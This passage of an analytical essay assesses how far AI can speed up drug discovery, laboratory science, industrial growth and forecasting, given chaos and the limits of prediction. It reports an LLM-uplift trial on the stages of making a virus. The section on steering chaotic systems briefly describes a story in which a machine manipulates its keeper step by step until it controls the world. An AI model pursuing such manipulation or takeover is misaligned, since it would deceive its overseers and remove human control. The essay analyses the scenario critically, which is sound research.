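| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 2a, with 71 patients | Lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml on the top dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two in Phase 3, with 786 patients planned in each | Expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
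| VRG50635 | ALS, a nerve disease | Early stage | Failed |
| SGR-2921 | Leukaemia | Early stage | Halted in 2025 after two deaths linked to treatment |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that it did far better than apremilast, an older pill on which only about 16 per cent of patients improved as much. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS’ Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* reports that zasocitinib later beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, in a direct comparison.

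But it's unclear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, chose a protein already known as a target and assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for zasocitinib, which the company identified in 2020.

AI had a much larger part in rentosertib, but the evidence that the drug works is weaker. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial divided its 71 patients among three doses and a placebo, so each group had only about 18 people. Treatment lasted just 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review that reports the gain in lung capacity, describes the drug as a possible milestone if larger trials confirm the effect.

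Judging the field by its two best-known drugs would overlook its failures. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts VRG50635 among several prominent setbacks, and IntuitionLabs lists SGR-2921 among the halted programmes.

Success rates across many drugs are more informative. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. In Phase 1, 80 to 90 per cent of them succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40 per cent, which is ordinary for the industry, according to the analysis.

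Other analysts use different comparison rates, which lead to different conclusions. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook puts the industry's average success rates at 40 to 65 per cent in Phase 1 and 29 per cent in Phase 2. By that standard, 40 per cent in Phase 2 is an improvement. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a slightly larger gap, 45 per cent against 29. The FDA's figures are about 70 per cent in Phase 1 and 33 per cent in Phase 2.

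If 85 per cent of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 1 and 40 per cent of those pass Phase 2, then 34 in every 100 reach Phase 3. For ordinary drugs, the number is 20 using the Boston Consulting Group's rates, 23 using the FDA's and about 15 using the middle of PitchBook's range. So roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as many AI-discovered drugs would reach Phase 3 from the same number of candidates, which is a useful gain but far less than fivefold.

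Even this may be luck, because PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by companies built around AI. If the true success rate in Phase 2 were 29 per cent, four or more of the ten would succeed by chance about a third of the time. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, also accepts that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate in patients, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

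If the gap between the phases is real, a plausible reason is that designing a safe, well-absorbed molecule is largely a chemistry problem, while whether blocking a protein will cure a disease depends on the whole body. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, told a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but not of patients.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

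A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of recording what is known, selecting an experiment, running it and learning from the outcome. Such laboratories can save time between experiments, and better choices of experiment can reduce the number needed.

The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab plans recipes for new powders, mixes and heats the ingredients, and identifies the product by scattering X-rays off it. If a recipe fails, the software tries another. The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and its original abstract claimed 41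 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Other chemists soon disputed whether the compounds were new and whether they had been identified correctly. The targets were computer-predicted crystals in which every element has its own fixed positions. In a real crystal, two similar elements may share positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The two cases are often hard to tell apart using X-ray scattering from a powder, so an apparently new ordered compound may be a disordered one that chemists already knew.

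*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of the A-Lab's reported successes and found that chemists had already reported related disordered compounds for 22 of them. This makes the original claim of novelty very doubtful, though it doesn't prove that the A-Lab made the disordered version each time.

In an *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's team explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They removed one compound that had been in the training data, re-examined the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36 of them, which lowered the success rate from 71 per cent to 63 per cent of 57 targets. The correction does little damage to the claim that robots can make a predicted powder without help, but much more to the claim that the laboratory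 had discovered dozens of materials in under three weeks.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (November 2026) suggests that prediction itself needs to improve. It reports attempts to make 34 materials that three large databases list as stable or very nearly so. Only three attempts produced new materials with the predicted kind of ordered structure. A fourth produced a new structure, but chemists had reported its composition in 1974. At that rate, a laboratory has to attempt about eleven predictions for each new ordered material. If half the predictions were right, it would need about two attempts, even with the same furnaces.

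The best recent speedup comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), Sargent and colleagues tested 30 catalysts in two hours and found a record-breaking one in 5 weeks. Ordinary methods would have taken an estimated 60 weeks, though nobody ran the slower search for comparison. The group's success also depended on people being able to inspect and edit the rules the software had learned.

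The A-Lab has since shown another use for robots. *The Precursor Genome* presents 1,035 reactions that the lab ran with 46 starting materials. That is exactly the number of possible pairs (46 × 45 ÷ 2), so skill in choosing which pairs to test hardly mattered. The same materials allow 15,180 combinations of three and 163,185 of four. As reactions involve more ingredients, testing every combination soon becomes impractical, and skill in choosing becomes more valuable.

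Mistakes also do more damage when robots are involved, because a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or use up scarce materials, whereas a false sentence from a language model wastes a reader's time. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the approach is also hard to scale because experiments cost far more than generating text and their results are noisy.

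### Novices with a language model

Most laboratories still depend on manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction on using language models, but no other teaching.

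The five tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

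The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people using them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without them. Model users also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through the steps of most tasks. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

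The models gave wrong sequences because they lacked skill, so better models may well avoid that mistake. The popularity of YouTube suggests a different obstacle, because watching someone handle cells conveys things that written instructions don't. Better written instructions may not help much with that, but a system that watched the novice through a camera might. The trial used models from mid-2025, without safety filters, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so it is poor evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. It also tested beginners, who may be less able than experts to notice when a model is wrong.

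### How close engineers are to the physical limits

In engineering, physics sometimes lets us calculate the headroom directly. For a heat engine, the Carnot limit on efficiency is

1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. The best gas-fired power stations turn about 64 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. With burning gas at about 1,900 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 84 per cent.

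Error-correcting codes are even closer to their limit. They add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair the damage done by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can reliably carry at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second, where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1 per cent more signal power than this limit requires.

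Computing has far more room to improve. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation. If such an operation has to erase 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

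| Technology | Greatest possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Electricity from the same gas | About 1.3 times |
| Signal power for the same message | Less than 1% |
| Arithmetic from the same energy | About 250,000 times |

Greater design skill could therefore add almost nothing to codes in this respect, but it might transform computing. Even there, practical limits can arrive long before physical ones. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that current chip technology could become only about 200 times more efficient, so most of the remaining improvement that physics allows would need a different technology.

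Each of these limits applies to one measure of one kind of device. Power stations can still become cheaper to build even if they can hardly become more efficient. Operators have made mobile networks carry far more data by adding antennas and frequencies, although Shannon's formula still limits how much each channel can carry. For many other goals, such as curing a disease, nobody knows where the limit is.

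### Whether simulation can replace the test

If a simulation were accurate enough, designers could skip many of the slow steps. Several companies now simulate drug trials, often in a month or less. KSL reports that one, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and that five of six were right. The company correctly predicted that Novartis's drug for a rare muscular dystrophy would disappoint. When the trial missed its goal, Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. The wrong forecast was that another Novartis drug would succeed.

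Such a filter could be very useful without being perfect. Suppose 12 per cent of candidates work, and a simulation is right five times in six, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't. Of every 100 candidates, it would pass 10 of the 12 good ones and about 15 of the 88 bad ones. So about 40 per cent of the drugs that went on to human trials would succeed, instead of 12 per cent, though the filter would also reject two good drugs.

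Six trials can't establish that accuracy, though, because someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time. Levitt's point about the lack of good models of patients suggests that simulations will do worst on new kinds of drug, for which there are few past trials to learn from. Regulators would still want human trials of the drugs that passed the simulations.

Robotics helps by running more tests at once. But as Amodei notes, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so faster tests matter as well as more laboratories. Drug trials, where tests are slow and models are poor, support the view that the bottleneck will last. The catalyst search suggests that it may not, because a test there takes hours and the software can learn from hundreds of them.

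### How fast automated industry could grow

Robots themselves have to be made in factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates yearly robot production by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
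|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Even 10 million humanoids a year would be about one for every 350 workers in the world. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car plant can take less than a year. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any.

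Denain and Rivière base part of their estimate on wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Building a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing took four years, despite wartime urgency and government money. But they assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

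Those robots are central to the case for much faster growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that machines will do mental work far more cheaply than people. It uses input-output analysis, which traces what each industry needs from the others, to estimate how fast the economy could grow without human labour. In this view, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, which depends mainly on how quickly machines and factories can build more machines and factories.

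*The Industrial Explosion*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the robots, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the whole series takes two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the series takes ten years. In both cases the number of robots would become infinite by the end, so something must slow the growth before then.

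One reader of the post suggests energy as a limit on growth. If a factory's solar panels take six months to collect the energy needed to build a second factory and its panels, the first copy can't be ready any sooner. Another reader thinks superintelligent designers might need less production experience than people do to halve their costs, which would speed up growth. Such designers could also shorten this minimum time if they found panels that took less energy to make.

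The two estimates are hard to compare because Denain and Rivière describe the first few years after a breakthrough, while the LessWrong post describes what might follow. A few years of ordinary construction could come before very rapid growth. The early pace would then depend on reducers and building sites, even if the later pace depended on how well the machines could redesign themselves.

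## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Simulated drug trials go wrong partly because nobody has a good model of a patient. In chaotic systems, even a perfect model's forecasts would soon fail, because tiny errors in measuring the starting state keep growing.

Chaotic systems can provide stronger evidence of a performance ceiling than the careers of Swedish executives do, because for a simple chaotic system we can calculate how far ahead even the most intelligent forecaster could predict.

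### A game of pinball

Heninger (2023) works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide.

Suppose two balls travel towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle between their new paths is at least 2*d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. By the time they have crossed a gap of width *G*, the distance between them is at least

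(2*G*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

More thinking doesn't help a forecaster predict the path of a bouncing ball, because the rules are simple geometry and the forecaster already knows them. Better equipment helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, so the forecast still fails after about the same number of bounces.

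Better measurement can still extend predictions somewhat before reaching that limit. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, someone who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, and someone with a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six. But going from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a ten-million-fold improvement, adds only ten bounces.

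### What extra precision buys

The same calculation works for any system whose errors grow at a steady rate. If an initial error *d* grows at rate *L*, it becomes *d*e^(*Lt*) after time *t*. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *D*, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for *t* gives the horizon:

*t* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*).

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that their growth rate *L* is about 0.46 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.46, or about 15 days. Another 15 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

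Heninger and Johnson describe these returns as logarithmic. They note that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offsetting an exponential increase in the problem's difficulty. Each extra day of forecast may still be worth a lot to a farmer or a navy.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula sets no final limit, since enough precision would extend the horizon to any length. But Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose 1963 paper launched modern chaos theory, proposed in 1969 that some fluids do have a limit. Even though they obey exact laws, they would become unpredictable within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, 2026).

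Small weather features change faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm about an hour, and a large storm system several days. An error in the forecast of gusts spreads to the forecast of thunderstorms, and from there to that of the storm system. Observing smaller features delays this only by the short time that errors in them take to reach the next size up.

The physicist Tim Palmer gives the arithmetic in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. In three-dimensional turbulence, halving the size of a swirl multiplies the time it takes to change by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest swirls take 5 days (a figure chosen for illustration), the longest possible horizon is

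5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The table compares this with an imaginary fluid in which swirls of every size take 5 days.

| Halvings of the smallest swirl that observers can measure | Horizon if every size takes 5 days | Horizon if smaller swirls change faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 days | 5.0 days |
| 1 | 10 days | 8.1 days |
| 2 | 15 days | 10.1 days |
| 5 | 30 days | 12.7 days |
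| 10 | 55 days | 13.4 days |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 13.5 days |

After ten halvings, the smallest swirls observers can see are about a thousandth of the original size. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by only about two hours.

This scaling argument doesn't apply to every fluid. Palmer excludes two-dimensional flow and a common set of simplified equations for large-scale weather. The atmosphere is much wider than it is deep, so its largest systems behave somewhat like a two-dimensional flow. We need observations and experiments to find out how well Lorenz's sum describes them.

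Lorenz looked for evidence in "analogues", pairs of past days with similar weather. He expected very similar pairs to drift apart faster, relative to their initial difference, than loosely similar ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) applies his method to laboratory measurements of a turbulent flow and reports the different kinds of error growth he expected. This result supports the theory of turbulence, but it doesn't support any particular limit, in days, on weather forecasts.

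### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the place and season give better forecasts. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used very detailed simulations to estimate how much further ahead forecasts could reach. They found that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to five days, which is what we would expect if errors double every 1.5 days. They also concluded that a limit probably exists even for a nearly perfect model with nearly perfect measurements.

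Machine-learning models offer a new way to test this. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they run much faster than ordinary simulations. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

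But Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments. Their result shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states, but a forecaster would have to find such a state in advance. Some of the adjustments may also have cancelled GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by 21 per cent at most, whereas GraphCast's ten-day errors had fallen by 86 per cent. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) addresses how to separate the two sources of error.

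Using these models to test the limit raises a more basic doubt. In physical simulations, smaller errors grow faster at first, as Lorenz's argument requires. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce this rapid early growth. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), they later found that errors also spread incorrectly from small to large scales in both Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora.

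A model with this fault can still produce excellent forecasts. Today's measurement errors are fairly large, and Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather handled errors of that size much as physical models do. But very small errors, the ones that matter for Lorenz's limit, grow too slowly in such a model, so it makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

The machine-learning work suggests that more accurate starting conditions could still improve forecasts within the first two weeks. It hasn't shown that anyone can forecast daily weather a month ahead.

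Many averages remain predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day five years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An insurer can make money by estimating average storm losses without predicting any particular storm. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. They think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but that it couldn't recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

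### Brains, traffic and markets

Showing that human affairs are chaotic is much harder, because nobody has the equations. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at several scales. Single neurons can behave either regularly or chaotically. In one experiment, a retina responded regularly to a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeated only every second flash, and above 15 it became chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about normal activity, which is hard to tell apart from noise.

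Traffic flow can be chaotic too. Financial markets show some signs of chaos, but they may be unpredictable mainly because anyone who finds a pattern can trade on it until it disappears.

AI Impacts argues that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within about a second. But much of what people do doesn't depend on the timing of particular neurons. Someone at breakfast could predict which train a commuter will catch, even though it may be impossible to predict her brain activity that far ahead.

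### What spreads on Twitter

Researchers have no equations for society, so they have to test how well they can predict it and then work out why their predictions fail. They often measure success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect forecasts give 1.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would retweet a post on Twitter. They had unusually rich data, including how the same content had done before, but their best model still explained less than half of the variation.

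They divide success into skill, which covers any stable quality of the thing in question, and luck. If *S* is success and *Q* is skill, the share of variation due to luck is

*F* = E[Var(*S*|*Q*)] / Var(*S*).

*F* is the share of total variation that remains among things of equal quality. Someone who knew the quality of everything perfectly could reach an R² of at most 1 − *F*.

An earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues discuss is some evidence that luck matters a lot. Its model predicted the average size of groups of similar cascades almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98, but explained only about 34 per cent of the variation among individual cascades. Similarly, someone who knows a die is fair can predict the average of many rolls but not the next roll.

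The match between averages doesn't prove that the rest is luck, because a better model might find differences within each group. So Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they knew everything. Forecasts there could be much more accurate if all the posts were of similar quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Small errors in judging quality, or small differences in quality between posts, substantially lowered the limit on accuracy.

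The paper concludes that the practical limits of prediction are probably close to the accuracy it achieved. That seems too strong for every possible forecaster, since one who judged quality better would have a higher limit. That improvement would be difficult, though, because in the simulation small mistakes about quality grow as a post spreads.

Success is much easier to predict once early results are in. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, because things that succeed early tend to keep succeeding. Martin and colleagues leave out such "peeking" because nobody can learn from it how to make a hit. But it can still bring power. A record company can release a hundred songs cheaply and then promote the three that do well, without having to predict which three.

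### Predicting children's grades

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes for individual children at age 15. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age 9, and could train their models on 2,121 children whose later school grades they knew.

The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19, which means its typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than if it had guessed the average grade for every child. The other outcomes were also hard to predict. The organisers found that the best entries did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, so a great deal of statistical skill had added very little accuracy.

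To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted.

Some causes of the children's outcomes arose after the forecast. One girl, known by the pseudonym Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died, and she later dropped out of school. A boy called Charles spent one term taking online classes in the basement, where he played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

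Other causes existed earlier, but the surveys had not measured them or had measured them too coarsely. Lundberg and colleagues found important examples in particular families, but they did not find a short list of extra questions that they thought would have much improved the predictions.

All these causes add to the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues call the rest learning error, which data on more children or a better method could reduce. The Challenge's training data had six times as many variables as children, so learning error may have been large. We therefore can't infer from the low R² how well an ideal forecaster would have done, even with the same surveys.

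### Whether a plateau is a ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling outcomes "unpredictable" on evidence like this. As with the lobbyist who telephoned about a bill, the irreducible error depends on the information set, or what the forecaster can know. They divide prediction errors into four parts:

- an imperfect model
- poor measurement of the outcome
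- missing or poorly measured information about its causes
- real randomness

Only the last of the four is permanent, and nobody can measure it directly, because it is whatever would remain after removing the other three. Yan and Rahal therefore argue that we can't know how close we are to the limit. They point to newer research using government records and children's autobiographical essays, which they say is beginning to allow high accuracy. These studies often predict different outcomes than the Challenge did, so the results aren't directly comparable.

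Prediction accuracy can plateau far below what is possible, even after years of work by clever statisticians. For example, someone who receives the digits of π one at a time, starting from the billionth, will guess about one in ten correctly, and ordinary statistics won't improve on that. But a person who recognises the sequence can predict every digit.

Yan and Rahal's argument gives no more support to the claim that a large improvement is possible than to the claim that it isn't. Some information also doesn't exist when the forecaster needs it. A medical record might have given some warning about Bella's father if he was already ill, but nothing recorded when Charles was nine could have shown that he would one day take his classes in the basement. In pinball, physics limits the information itself, so Heninger can calculate a ceiling on prediction, while the Fragile Families researchers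 can only report how well predictions scored.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for estimating from data the upper limit on how accurately a system can be predicted. A good estimate would show researchers whether to keep improving their algorithms. But a method that looks for patterns in past records could easily classify the digits of π as noise, even though they can be computed exactly.

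Even where better prediction is possible, it may require too much knowledge and data. The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel separates three quantities that people often confuse: the noise that no one can predict; *E*, how much information the past contains about the future; and *C*, how much a forecaster has to know and keep track of to make the best prediction. His example of a high *C* is archaeology, where establishing one fact about the distant past can take an enormous amount of expertise and data.

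He suggests looking at the ratio *E*/*C*. If it is low, a field can have a high ceiling while extra intelligence brings only modest gains. Extra intelligence helps most when there is a lot to predict, the prediction is too complicated for people, and the ratio is still favourable. These conditions may fit language, with its "cloud laws", better than the life of a single child. Nobody has measured *E* or *C* for politics or business, so for now the ratio mostly helps explain how a field can have both a high ceiling and low returns.

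### Steering what nobody can forecast

Heninger argues that people who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Pinball is a poor example of this because, as he notes, expert players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *you can't predict a game of pinball* relays a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. Even if that is exaggerated, the twelve-bounce limit on prediction clearly doesn't reduce their scores very much.

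Feedback can work even in the chaotic part. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce to return it to within a tenth of a millimetre of its planned path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the machine could correct it again. It could keep the ball bouncing between the disks indefinitely with measurements accurate to only a tenth of a millimetre. Without correction, even atomic precision, which is a million times finer, fails after 12 bounces.

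Engineers already do this with fast control systems that hold the hot, unstable plasma inside experimental fusion reactors. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but will stand upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because small pushes grow. In the early 1980s, NASA used small, well-timed burns and five passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel. To do this, the engineers had to know where each burn would take the spacecraft. A small disturbance may also change next month's weather, but nobody can predict how, so nobody can use one to produce a sunny day.

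According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires the right kind of pushes, made before errors grow too large. If errors double every 1.5 days, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 between daily corrections, but by a factor of about a thousand if corrections are 15 days apart. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts suggests that weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments. Completely controlling a brain would take more than one precise intervention a second, some of them deep inside it.

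This seriously weakens the argument from chaos as a general limit on power, though chaos still rules out some plans. AI Impacts mentions stories in which a machine says something to its keeper, who uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a long chain of events ends with the machine in control of the world. No intelligence could arrange that in advance, because too many steps would depend on unpredictable details. A plan that let the machine watch what happened and intervene at every step would be much harder to rule out.

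*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also points out that a crude version of the argument would prove that people can't achieve anything either, since we live in the same chaotic world. The useful question is how many predictable patterns people have yet to find, which we can't work out from chaos theory. AI Impacts similarly concludes, in response to Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos, that chaos may narrow the gap between people and machines, but not necessarily to near zero, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system also takes skill.

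Control requires more than intelligence. The systems that hold a fusion plasma in place are fast rather than clever, and they depend on powerful magnets. Even a brilliant forecaster could not confine the plasma without them.

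## Forecasting political and economic events

Nobody can calculate how accurate political and economic forecasts could get, but researchers have scored them for decades and have recently compared AI systems with very good human forecasters. These comparisons are the best available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained people are already close to the limit.

### What Tetlock's tournaments found

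Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in 2005 that the experts often did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

An American intelligence agency ran a later tournament from 2011 to 2015, which had more hopeful results. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of volunteers. Each year they gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2 per cent. About 70 per cent of these kept the title the following year, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected by luck alone. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and the teams were about 23 per cent more accurate.

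In a 2015 study, Mellers and colleagues measured how skill affects how far ahead people can forecast. Their measure was discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to events that then happen than to events that don't. According to Hindustan Times, superforecasters discriminated as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

So ordinary forecasters were far below the limit of achievable accuracy. We can't tell from this result how far below it the superforecasters were. Another step up in skill might not extend the forecasting horizon from 300 days to 1,500, because it may add to the horizon rather than multiply it, as better measurement did on the pinball table.

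### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

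Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from public records such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. As Epoch AI points out, nobody knows the outcomes when the systems submit their forecasts, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

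ForecastBench converts the Brier score *B* into an index,

100 × (1 − √*B*),

which gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50 per cent.

The superforecasters and AI systems on ForecastBench answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions since then, so ForecastBench has to adjust for question difficulty to compare the two groups. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

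On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and beat the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different, later set of questions, so it is now the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

This method assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It also says that the margins of error overlap considerably, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with the machines being ahead. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap like the one between them would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The figure was about 15 per cent for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to find a clear difference doesn't show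 that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

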